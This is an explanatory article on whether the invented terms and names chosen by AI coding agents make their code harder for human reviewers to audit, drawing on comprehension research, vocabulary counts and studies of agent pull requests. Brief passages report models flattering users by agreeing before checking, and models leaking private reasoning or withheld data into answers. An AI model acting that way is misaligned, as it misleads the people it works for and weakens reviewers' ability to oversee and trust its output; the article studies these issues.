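# Identifier Names and Human Review of AI-Written Code

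## What names do for a person reviewing code

An identifier is the name a program's author chooses for a variable (which holds a value), a function (which carries out a task) or a class (which bundles data with the functions that act on it). Many software teams have a second person read new code before it is added to the program, and identifiers are among that reader's main clues to what the code is for. The author is now often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs tests and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. In 2026 developers began to complain that agents invent terms a newcomer to the code cannot follow. How much that matters depends on how names affect a reader's understanding, which researchers have studied since the late 1970s, nearly always with code that people wrote.

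### What a reviewer decides

A reviewer reads a proposed set of changes and decides whether to accept it. The changes normally arrive as a pull request, a page that shows the added and removed lines along with a title, a description and a discussion thread. On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Google requires review for almost every change to its own code, and an approval there means that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google puts more weight on understanding than on finding errors, because people will read the code many more times than anyone writes it, and whatever puzzles the reviewer will puzzle later readers too.

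AI agents now both open and review pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) lists Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the systems that open them, and CodeRabbit and Sourcery among those that review them. GitHub does not let the person who assigned a task to Copilot, its own agent, approve the resulting pull request, and Copilot's reviews do not count towards required approvals. If a project requires approval, the approval must therefore come from someone who did not assign the task and may never have seen the session in which the agent chose the names.

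*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review and that the people involved often steer the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that when people do review agent-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code. Comments that seek understanding make up 17% of human reviewers' comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026).

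These figures come from agent-written code, but none of them isolates the effect of names. The drop from 31% to 17% could mean that agents write clearer code, or that reviewers have stopped asking because no human author is there to answer. Repository counts cannot show which explanation is right, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies give little insight into how an individual reviewer assesses an AI-authored change.

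### Renaming without changing the program

Deißenböck and Pizka write in *Concise and Consistent Naming* that identifiers are technically only aliases for memory addresses. The software that translates or runs a program only has to tell one name from another. A programmer can therefore replace an identifier everywhere it occurs and the program will run exactly as before, which is called behaviour-preserving renaming. The new name must not already stand for something else in the same part of the program, and the change must reach any place that looks the name up as text, such as a column in a database.

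For an experiment in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson replaced the variable names in working Java functions with a, b, c and so on, in order of appearance. The code still compiled, but the names now conveyed nothing. Companies that want to hide how their software works do the same, and Deißenböck and Pizka observe that scrambling the identifiers alone makes a program laborious to understand.

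A name's descriptive content is for readers, who now include language models. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that these models' performance on code also changes with the names in it.

Names also make up most of the text in source code. Avidan and Feitelson write that identifiers account for about a third of the tokens in large open-source projects (a token is the smallest unit of source text, such as a word or a bracket) and about two thirds of the characters. Their figures come from Deißenböck and Pizka's count of Eclipse, a programming tool with some two million lines of Java. Identifiers were 2.87 million of its 8.77 million tokens, or 33%, and at nearly nine characters each they made up 72% of the characters. One Java project from the mid-2000s is thin evidence for a claim about large projects in general, and the count leaves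 out comments. Java programmers favour long names, so the share would probably be lower in terser languages. Even at half the share, names would be a large part of what a reviewer reads.

### Two ways of reading

Wyrich's short history of the field in *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) traces theories of how people understand code back to two proposals. In 1979, Shneiderman and Mayer argued that programmers work out what small groups of statements do, then join these chunks into larger ones until the whole program makes sense. Researchers call this bottom-up reading. Brooks, in a 1978 essay and a fuller 1983 model, described the reverse, top-down reading, in which the reader guesses the program's purpose as soon as any information arrives, then tests the guess against the code and refines it. Readers can test a guess by simulating the program line by line, running it on chosen cases, or looking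 for cues that contradict the guess (*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, 2019).

Programmers switch between these ways of reading according to task and context, as *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) recounts. Wyrich also describes work by Koenemann and Robertson, who concluded that reading is mainly top-down and that people fall back on tracing when they have no hypothesis, when their hypothesis fails, or when a piece of code is directly relevant to their task.

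A reader's guess about what code does starts from a cue, which Brooks called a beacon. Avidan and Feitelson define a beacon as a code element that helps explain the code's function beyond the element's own immediate use. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives two beacons for sorting, a statement that swaps two values inside a loop and a procedure named Sort. In an example from *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues, 2017), a reader who sees a function called `arrayAverage` expects a loop, a running sum, a counter and a division, finds them, and understands the function within seconds. Without the name and other familiar cues, the same reader must work out what each statement means and hold it in memory until the function's purpose is clear.

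Names suit this role partly because a function's name and the names of its inputs stand at the top, where the reader sees them before the details. A variable must also have some name, whereas written documentation is often missing or out of date. Experienced programmers expect a function's name to match its content, which Soloway and Ehrlich counted among the unwritten rules of programming. But names go out of date too when, as Deißenböck and Pizka point out, programmers change what a piece of code does and leave the old name in place.

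A beacon can also direct attention to a particular spot in the code. One function in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment reversed part of a list and stopped one place short of the given end position. All six developers who began with single-letter names missed this, although the code contained a "-1". They noticed it when the experimenters revealed the input's real name, `endIndexExclusive`.

The laboratory evidence for beacons is weaker than their place in the theory would suggest. Siegmund and colleagues put 11 programmers in a brain scanner and saw less activation when the programmers could read from familiar cues than when they had to work bottom-up. The team could not isolate an effect of the identifiers, and *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018) reports no significant effect from beacons. The participants had studied the cue-based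 snippets before the scan, so their expectations may have come from that training as much as from any name. Reading with an expectation seems to be easier, but it is less certain how much of that expectation a name supplies.

*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) observed ten experienced reviewers as they handled 25 changes from their own queues. In 23 of the 25, the reviewer began by gathering context, mostly from the title and description, and formed an idea of what the change ought to contain. One reviewer read a title about counting "lazy loads", predicted that the author would count them per request and log the result, and then found code that did so. File and variable names help reviewers connect the stated goal to the lines that carry it out. Reviewers also worked in the other direction, first establishing what the code did and then inferring its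 purpose.

Reviewers often decided whether to approve a change by whether it matched their expectations. "This is pretty much what I expected to see", one remarked before approving. Reviewers also cut corners. Another reviewer, faced with a very large change, trusted the automated tests to show that nothing had broken. A reviewer who does not trace every line needs another way to understand the rest of the code, and names are a readily available source.

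### One faulty line under five sets of names

Suppose an online shop has a rule that a refund may not exceed the amount the customer paid. A customer orders goods worth $100, uses a $20 discount, pays $80 and later asks for $90 back, which the shop should refuse. An agent has written the check, but its code compares the refund with the $100 order total and allows it. Without a discount, the order total equals the amount paid, so a test that uses only full-price orders will pass.

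| Kind of name | The faulty line |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | `if refund_amount > order_total: reject()` |
| Abbreviated | `if rfnd_amt > ord_tot: reject()` |
| Single letters | `if a > b: reject()` |
| Invented term | `if refund_amount > ledger_anchor: reject()` |
| Misleading | `if refund_amount > amount_paid: reject()` |

Code above this line adds up the list prices of the goods and stores the sum under a name that also differs in each version. All five programs behave identically and pay out $10 too much.

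A descriptive name uses ordinary or domain words to convey what the thing is or does. A reviewer who has the rule in mind expects the amount paid, so they can see the error on the line when they read `order_total` instead. They still have to remember that discounts make the two figures differ, which the name `total_before_discount` would make unnecessary. The abbreviation `ord_tot` gives the same information as `order_total` to anyone who expands it correctly.

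The letter `b` is an opaque name, meaning that a reader learns nothing from it. The reader has no expectation to check and can understand `b` only by finding where it got its value. A reviewer who does so will see list prices and may well realise what is wrong.

`ledger_anchor` is an invented term. Its author coined it, and it has no established meaning in the project, in retail or in programming. A newcomer learns no more from it than from `b`, but it looks as if it should mean something. The reviewer may stop to look it up, or may assume that it refers to some sensible accounting figure and move on. Somebody who followed the agent's session might know exactly what it stands for. Terms that only such insiders understand are called local jargon.

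A misleading name suggests behaviour that the code does not have. With `amount_paid`, the line matches the rule word for word, so a top-down reader sees their guess confirmed. They can find the error only by tracing the value back to its source. In *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, Avidan (2016) judged misleading names worse than meaningless ones, based on a few Java functions.

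Deißenböck and Pizka tried to define such distinctions precisely. They call a naming system consistent if it pairs concepts and names one to one. An identifier is correct if it names the concept that the code implements or a more general one. In their example of a function that computes permutations, the name `p` is incorrect, `transformation` is correct but too broad to help much, and `permutation` is what a reader needs. In the refund check, `amount` would also be correct but too broad to help much.

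The scheme fits the refund example awkwardly in two ways. It rules out both `b` and `amount_paid`, since neither names the order total or anything more general, but a careful reviewer would look up what `b` means and has a reason not to check `amount_paid`. And if a project adopted `ledger_anchor` as its one name for the order total, the name would be consistent and correct but wouldn't help a newcomer. A reviewer from outside the project needs legible naming, which lets a reader new to the code predict correctly what it does.

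The refund error is a semantic defect, meaning that the program runs but produces an unintended result. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* that to find such a defect, a reader must know both what the code should do and what it does. They gave developers the same faulty Java code under two sets of names, and the developers found semantic defects faster with the more descriptive set. Names might also change the detection rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers find. Or they might change neither speed nor detection rate, and only make the code more or less pleasant to read.

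The three need separate measurements because, as Wyrich reports, most studies that compared common measures of code comprehension found no correlation between them. A reviewer who finds an agent's code easier to read after a renaming may still let the $90 refund through.

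## The view that AI agents' invented terms make code harder to audit

One of the fullest statements of the complaint about invented terms is *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, published in August 2026 on John D. Cook's blog about mathematics and programming. It draws on the writer's experience with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, mostly on Python code. The writer grants that the code is readable at first glance and has no names like `iiii` or `a87275`, but finds on closer reading that the agent "often invents terminology that cannot instantly be understood by the reader" and defines functions around abstractions that fit the subject poorly.

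When the writer objected to one of these functions, the agent replied that the code was "naming implementation mechanics instead of stating intent". Suppose an agent had put the shop's refund check into a separate function. The name `compare_against_cap` would describe the mechanics, while `refund_exceeds_amount_paid` would state the intent. From the first name, a reviewer would learn only that the function compares something with a limit, which the code already shows, and would still have to work out which limit the rule calls for. With the second, they would open the function expecting the amount paid, find `order_total`, and have a reason to question the code. A reviewer who never opened the function would miss the error under either name.

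The agent's reply adds little to the case, because language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes 2023 research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that people rating answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, and that models trained on such ratings learn to agree first and check afterwards. The writer's struggle with the function is better evidence, but it is one person's experience with one agent, and the post gives no examples of the invented terms. The post also lists two faults of the opposite kind, where the agent supplies no name. The agent repeats a long expression instead of storing it under a meaningful name, and it leaves unexplained numbers in the code.

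The post argues that people will still read source code because they sometimes have to debug it or audit it for compliance. An auditor may well arrive after the agent's session has ended. If the agent never defined its coined terms in the code, the auditor must trace or guess what each one means, as with `ledger_anchor` in the refund check. This is the strongest form of the case against invented terms, but it depends on agents coining names in the code itself, not just using unfamiliar words in the messages around it.

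### Coined, borrowed and worn-out words

Much of the vocabulary that developers complain about is older than the agents. "Seam", for instance, has been a software engineering term for two decades, meaning a place where a programmer can change what a program does without editing the code there. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a translator for the style nicknamed "Claudish", after Anthropic's model Claude. He says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of the words already existed in various technical fields but were unfamiliar to him. To him, Claude is distinctive in how often it uses these words, how it combines them, and how much it packs into a short statement. A model can draw on the terminology of many fields at once, and no single reader is likely to know it all.

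Chinese developers make the same complaint, and translation adds to the difficulty. In *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不* (roughly, "Is there any AI left that talks like a human?"), Jay (2026) describes checking Claude's overnight coding and finding phrases that translate as "ledger 15/15 all green" and "single leg misfiring". One commenter pointed out that the second was probably a literal translation of "one leg is dead", and that English-speaking developers often call two parallel or backup paths "legs". The term that looked invented was therefore probably ordinary English jargon.

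A reviewer can look up a borrowed term, whereas a search for `ledger_anchor` would turn up nothing useful. But a borrowed term can lose its meaning through overuse. Jadhav writes that "a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything", citing "load-bearing", which Claude applied to functions, paragraphs and, in one secondhand report, fictional characters. One user found the word 0.5 times per 10,000 words in output from Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 times in output from its successor, Opus 4.7. Jadhav calls one person's count a thin basis for a 24-fold rise, but considers the complaints consistent enough to leave no doubt that use of the word jumped.

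### Two counts of agents' favourite words

Hillel Wayne, who writes a programming newsletter, noticed the word "spine" in a couple of AI-generated specifications he was working on. They were in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system should behave. In *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, Wayne (2026) counted public pull requests with "spine" in the title, because GitHub's search cannot filter code by date. He found over 17,000 between January and 1 September 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025. The total number of public pull requests had grown only about 1.5 times, so the share with "spine" in the title rose roughly thirteenfold.

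Use of "lane" also rose about 30-fold, "seam" 20-fold, "truth" 15-fold, "ladder" 10-fold and "proof" 8-fold. "Lamp", which Wayne checked too, did not rise unusually. He counted only titles because descriptions can mislead. In 2022, over 30,000 pull requests had "ladder" in their descriptions, but nearly all of them were automated updates of one software library whose release notes contained the word.

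Wayne chose most of these words because he or a colleague had already noticed them, so little can be inferred from the list about agents' vocabulary as a whole. The search also doesn't identify who wrote a title. Many of the "spine" pull requests in a sample Wayne checked named Claude or Cursor as co-author, but he could not tie the rise to one model. He also cites newsletter writer Gergely Orosz's figure that GitHub received 71.7 million more AI-written pull requests in 2026 than the year before. A word that agents have always used often would become more common simply because agents write more, so the count is good evidence that they favour "spine" but not that their preference for it is growing.

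The word is also still rare. It appears in 17,000 of the period's about 110 million public pull request titles, or roughly one in 6,500. "Gate" is much more common. Wayne puts it at one title in 300, though the 700,000 titles in his chart would be closer to one in 160.

Louis Abraham had a program group pull request descriptions by their wording, without telling it which words to look for. According to his project notes, which Gruber (2026) quotes on the technology blog Daring Fireball, the program identified eight writing styles and assigned each description to one of them. One style's share of the descriptions rose from 1.0% at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026.

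This avoids the problem of choosing words in advance. Gruber takes the result as evidence of how repetitive Claude is, but the sorting used no information about who or what wrote each description. Other models may share the style, and people who work with agents all day may have picked it up, as Deng says he has. Forcing every description into one of eight groups may also make the groups look more distinct than they are. Still, a change from 1% to 45% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and it very probably reflects the spread of agents. It shows that much of the text reviewers now read uses one recognisable vocabulary, though not necessarily a difficult one.

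### Do the same words get into the code?

An agent could use invented terms such as "spine" and "gate" in a pull request's title or description and still give its variables plain names such as `order_total` and `customer_id`. Two large comparisons suggest that what agents write about their code stays close to it in subject. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions match the content of their changes slightly better than people's do. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared 33,596 agent-written pull requests with 6,618 human ones and found a similarly small advantage in commit messages, with similarity scores of 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. These scores indicate that the text and the code are about the same thing, but not that they share invented terms.

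Other evidence suggests that the style of an agent's prose is a poor guide to the style of its code. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared changes by agents and people within the same projects and found the largest difference in message length. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people. Differences in the code itself were smaller and varied by agent. For the number of distinct tokens in a change, the effect size was 0.26 for Claude Code and 0.09 for Cursor, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every agent change has more distinct tokens than every human one.

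Two studies have measured identifiers directly. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, searched the change messages of public projects created in September 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. Projects with a match had longer names on average in all six programming languages examined. Function names in Python averaged 15.99 characters in the matching projects and 13.69 in the others, and in Rust the averages were 16.5 and 12.7. The names of functions and their inputs also contained more words. The matching projects followed each language's usual way of joining words more closely, such as underscores in Python and capital letters in Java.

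Longer names made of several words seem helpful to reviewers because they are usually more descriptive. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example of a model replacing the variable `ml` with `max_length` when it rewrote a program. Most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also used fewer single-letter variable names than people did.

However, neither study can detect invented terms. `ledger_anchor` and `refund_amount` score the same on every measure that Tamura and Tsugawa use, because both have 13 characters and two words joined by an underscore. To count coined terms, researchers would have to check each new name against the words already used in the project, its domain and programming in general, and nobody appears to have published such a count. The studies' dates also limit the evidence. The models that Xu and colleagues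 tested came out before the 2026 complaints. Tamura and Tsugawa copied their projects' code in September 2026, so it may include later work, but they sorted the projects by messages from the previous autumn. A message that mentions Claude may also come from a handwritten program that uses Claude.

Pham and Ghaleb found that, among functions and classes that were later removed, those introduced by agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for human-written ones. This finding could support either side. A reviewer may work out what a strange name means only for it to be removed the same week, but few later readers will have to understand a name that is removed so soon.

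### Measuring how difficult agents' prose is

The most careful study of the complaint, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), also concerns prose. The researchers looked for sentence features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They tested nine large models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in its Sol, Terra and Luna versions, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They used five small open models for comparison. In all, they collected 120 casual conversations, 980 essays and 45 coding sessions.

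In the coding sessions, each of the nine large models worked on five small Python projects from GitHub. The opening message asked the model to look for bugs and fix those it was confident about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then played the project's owner, asking about particular findings and questioning changes that looked risky. It could see only the agent's messages, not the code. A session normally ran for 11 exchanges, and the researchers analysed each session's final reply from the agent.

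| Feature | Example from a model's reply |
|---|---|
| Three or more nouns in a row | "dotfile backup path handling" |
| Word pairs absent from a large sample of human text | "verified red against the original" (of a test that failed on the old code) |
| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" |
| Verbs for living things with a lifeless subject | "`is_file()` swallows that and returns False" |
| Relative clauses that omit "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" |

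They also measured how far apart grammatically linked words stand, and how unpredictable each word is given the two before it.

To judge whether the counts were high, Clark and colleagues made two comparisons, one of them with human writing of roughly the same kind. They used film and television subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated school essays for the essays. All nine large models used more lifeless subjects with verbs for living things, and more rare word sequences, than people did. Most of them also put linked words further apart, stacked more nouns, and dropped "that" more often in conversation.

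These human comparisons are weakest for the coding sessions. The team did not score the StackExchange posts for inanimate subjects or for nouns used as verbs. It also used those posts to decide which word pairs were rare, so they could not serve as a baseline for that measure. The two clearest differences between models and people therefore come from the essays. StackExchange is also an imperfect match because people there write for strangers, while an agent reports to someone it has been talking to for several turns.

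For the second comparison, the researchers had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes less common after translation, the model could have written the same thing without it. For nearly all the large models, rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects all became less common, and in the chat and coding settings stacked nouns generally did too.

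Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording no matter who wrote the original, so some drop in rare word sequences was expected. Results from the small models help rule this out as the whole explanation. Rare word sequences changed little or not at all in text from the two Llama models and the basic version of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They changed as much in text from Olmo Think, a version trained to reason before answering, as in text from the large models.

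The style also varies between model versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of these the margins of error did not overlap. Jay, writing as a user, likewise found that Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using jargon. A capable model therefore doesn't have to write in this style.

The study has two gaps for code reviewers. The researchers counted features known to make reading harder, but they didn't have anyone read the text and answer questions about it. They also removed all code blocks before the analysis and replaced every identifier in the remaining sentences with the same placeholder word, because identifiers would have confused a program that analyses English grammar, so the study contains no information about the names these agents chose.

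Any extension from prose to identifier names has to rest on the resemblance between them. A compound identifier such as `retry_budget_gate_state` is a stack of nouns without connecting words, so a reader has to work out which noun modifies which, much as they would in a sentence. Human programmers also write names like this, because most programming languages do not allow spaces in them. A high rate of stacked nouns in agents' identifiers would therefore be meaningful only in comparison with the rate in human-written code.

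### Why an agent might coin terms

Clark and colleagues suggest that the cause is how companies train models after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate human text. In much of this later training, a program checks whether the model's answer is right, for instance by running tests on its code, and the training makes successful answers more likely. An answer can succeed even if nobody understands it. A model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, which favours packing more into fewer words. Earlier training on human ratings tended to reward longer answers, so the researchers think automatic checking is the more likely source of the compression.

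The argument applies especially to identifiers, because renaming them does not change what a program does. A reward based only on tests of the program's behaviour would be the same for `ledger_anchor` as for `order_total`. Such a reward would favour neither clear names nor strange ones, so the explanation for strange names also needs something that rewards brevity.

To see what such a reward does, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, one usually slightly shorter, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The model earned a point for a correct, well-formed sentence and lost a small amount, λ, for every token (a word or part of a word). In some runs, a second penalty, of strength β, discouraged changes from the model's original behavior.

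The researchers derive how far this training should in theory push the model. If the shorter wording saves Δ tokens, then

ln(new odds of the short wording) = ln(old odds) + λΔ/β

With β = 0.04 and the strongest length penalty they tried, λ = 0.1, saving one token makes the last term 2.5, which multiplies the odds of the short wording by about 12. A model that used the short wording half the time would end up using it about 92% of the time. With λ = 0.01, that share would be only 56%. If β is zero, nothing in the formula limits the shift, and it continues for as long as training does.

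Without the second penalty, every run with any length penalty ended up almost always using the short wording, while runs without a length penalty ended up anywhere from never using it to always using it. With the second penalty, the shift was more gradual. The habit also spread to similar phrases that the model had not seen in training, such as "sure the door was locked" without "that". Of four unrelated constructions the team tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only in runs without the second penalty.

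So a reward for brevity can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse language, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a model invent vocabulary, in prose or in code. Here the model earned its point only if it used every phrase from the description word for word and kept the original verb, so it could not coin words. Its short wordings were also ordinary English.

The evidence from real projects doesn't obviously fit a pressure towards brevity either. Agents write longer names and much longer messages than people do, and according to the post on Cook's blog, they write two to three times as much code as necessary. This evidence could still fit if the pressure is to put more meaning into each phrase. `ledger_anchor` is longer than `total`, but it is far shorter than "the sum of the list prices before any discount", and the agent can reuse it for the rest of the session. If so,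 agents should coin more terms the longer they work. Clark and colleagues speculate similarly about prose, because the difficult features were less marked in the essays, which each model wrote in answer to a single prompt.

Some developers suspect a more direct cause, which is that the model's private working notes leak into what it delivers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user normally sees little or none of it. Jay repeats a claim from a YouTube analysis that companies trained models to write these notes in a clipped "caveman" style to save computing power, and that the style then carried over into the answers. In support of the idea, some users report code comments that describe the agent's latest edit or cite a notes file missing from the project. Users also cause some of the terseness themselves. Jay mentions an add-on, starred by more than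 100,000 GitHub users, that instructs agents to write as few words as possible.

The idea that working notes leak into vocabulary is still a conjecture, although researchers have documented other kinds of leaks. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models sometimes confuse their reasoning with their answer and so reveal private data they were supposed to withhold. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes a test for answers that expose the model's deliberation, with phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". In Clark's study, three of the 70 essays by Kimi K2.5 began with stretches of reasoning, which the researchers cut. These leaks involved whole passages or facts, and none of the studies traced a coined term from the notes to a variable name.

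Olmo Think's results fit both explanations. It was the only small model that wrote working notes and the only one whose training had centred on reasoning. A more informative experiment would give the same agent the same coding tasks with its notes switched on and off, and count the coined names in the finished code. With the notes off, most of the names should disappear if they come from the notes, but remain if they come from a writing habit the model learned in training.

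## The view that size, structure and correctness matter more than names

Invented terms are only one of the complaints in *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*. The agent also left files unsplit even when they passed 10,000 lines, wrote functions that take 10 to 20 inputs, and kept producing slightly different versions of the same helper function instead of one shared version. In *AI Is still making code worse*, a blog post from late 2025, a developer reports getting good code from agents that work under the right guardrails, but finds that without them the code drifts towards long functions and nested conditions.

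These faults are harder to repair than a bad name, which a programmer can replace in seconds. Suppose the agent had written the shop's refund check in two files, with the same error in both. If a reviewer spotted the error in one file and had it corrected, the shop would still overpay refunds because of the other. Clear names in the first file would not have revealed that the second existed. This is a hidden dependency, where two pieces of code have to change together although nothing in the program links them.

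### Too much code to read

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of what developers say about reviewing agents' work. The researchers collected blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand which factors developers believe affect which others. Most accounts start with the volume of code. A team's capacity to review grows only as fast as it hires people, while each developer with an agent can produce several times as much code as before. Some reviewers respond by reading less carefully. One practitioner wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". Others spend more of their day on review, find it draining, and then do it less well.

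Developers also blame the code's polished look, which makes reviewers less suspicious, and the lack of a human author who could explain why it was written that way, which leaves reviewers to reconstruct the intent. Agarwal and colleagues do not list names among the main causes.

The researchers present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, include companies that sell review tools, and may include AI-written text. The sources can show which causes developers blame, but not how many hours each adds to a review.

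Figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* fit the complaint about volume. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and not quality, so the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. But quantity is what matters to a reviewer, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey, commissioned by Undo, that found the bottleneck in debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo has an interest in that result because it sells tools for tracing the causes of failures.

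The pressure seems to come more from the number of pull requests than from their size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared merged pull requests in popular Python projects and found no significant difference between agents and people in the number of lines changed. Claude's pull requests were somewhat larger than people's, and Copilot's were somewhat smaller.

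### Whether agents' naming is already good enough

A second argument for the view is that models now choose names about as well as people do. Anthropic calls code good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. The company reports that in late 2025 many of its staff thought Claude's code was still harder to understand and build on than human code at Anthropic, but that the two are roughly equal in this respect as of mid-2026. It expects Claude's code to be better within the year.

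This is the opinion of staff at Anthropic, which makes the model. Anthropic adds that "there isn't full consensus among staff", and it does not report how many people hold the view or whether anyone tested it on readers. The statement is about understandable code in general and does not mention names. Anthropic's engineers also work with Claude every day, so they may have learned its usual terms without noticing, an advantage a newcomer would not have.

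In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, write Python functions for 2,735 tasks that people had already solved. About a third of the tasks came from real projects and the rest from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The researchers then used a formula to score each function for readability, based on features such as line length, layout and wording. The models' functions scored higher than the human ones in 57% of comparisons on the real-project tasks and 51% on the puzzles, so overall the two were about equally readable by this measure. The comparison did not test whether people could understand the code, and the formula's results matched human ratings of other code about 74% of the time.

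Two of the researchers examined 1,000 pairs of functions to find out what makes code hard to read. Each pair consisted of a human solution and the model solution that had scored highest. The researchers labelled the problems in the less readable function of each pair, and a function could have several.

| Problem | Labels on models' code | Labels on human code |
|---|---|---|
| Needless complexity | 48 | 41 |
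| Comments that repeat the code | 24 | 3 |
| Poor naming | 21 | 22 |
| Poor structure | 16 | 24 |
| Inconsistent style | 15 | 58 |
| Missing comments | 10 | 60 |
| Unexplained numbers or text values | 8 | 7 |
| Duplicated code | 2 | 6 |
| Parts that depend too much on each other | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 221 |

Naming accounts for about 15% of the problems in the models' code and 10% of those in human code, though the number of naming problems is almost the same in both. It is the third most common problem in the models' code, well behind needless complexity. This supports the view that names are a smaller issue than structure, at least within a single function.

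The study is much weaker evidence about agents at work on a large program. Each function was at most 100 lines long and written in response to a single request, so no model had a long session in which to build up local jargon. The researchers counted a name as poor if it was vague, misleading or didn't fit its purpose, but someone who sees only one function can't tell whether `ledger_anchor` is an established term in the project. The study also can't detect large structural faults. Ye and colleagues attribute the zero for excessive dependence to the size of the code samples, since such problems usually appear across files. The same probably applies to duplication, which developers complain about but which got only two labels.

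Some of the other categories also overlap with naming. The researchers found that models sometimes use several variables for the same purpose, and recorded this separately as redundant variables. Deißenböck and Pizka would call it inconsistent naming, and a reader has to work out whether the two or three names mean different things.

Poor naming would also be less of a worry if asking for better names easily prevented it. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording with Claude 4.6 on 328 small programming problems, using 16 versions of the prompt for each. Adding a description of the desired style, or a list of things to avoid, to a bare task description made the code more readable. When the prompt already had everything else, only the function's signature, which usually gives its name, its inputs and their types, made a significant difference. Telling the model to act as an expert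 made no significant difference, nor did naming the type of problem. All the components together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability scores.

The style description covered formatting, naming and comments together, so the gain may have nothing to do with names. The result for signatures suggests more strongly that names matter, because a person who writes a signature chooses the names of the function and its inputs. The signature may help because the model no longer has to choose those names, although it also guides how the model organises the function.

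### Fewer bugs, slightly longer reviews

Evidence about bugs would most directly support putting correctness first. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent-written pull request into four equal periods and drew the same number of each kind from every period.

To find the changes that had caused bugs, they first searched the projects' histories for changes whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", and treated these as repairs. They then applied SZZ, a standard method that attributes each bug to the change that last touched the repaired lines before the repair. A pull request counted as bug-inducing if it contained at least one change that SZZ had linked to a bug.

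In all four quarters, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of people's introduced bugs. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (p = 0.021), where the effect size was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible. If agents and people were equally likely to cause bugs, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 8% of the time. The result is good evidence that agents don't cause many more bugs than people, but it only weakly supports the claim that they cause fewer.

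The method is also imprecise. In an earlier test that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, the same SZZ software found 67% of the known bug-causing changes, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused bugs. If these errors affect agents and people equally, they make any real difference between the two look smaller.

A bigger problem is that agents and people may have been doing different work. The researchers matched the pull requests by project and period but not by task, and agents most often worked on documentation, updates to outside software and tests. Correcting a help page, for example, is unlikely to break anything, so the lower share could come from easier tasks.

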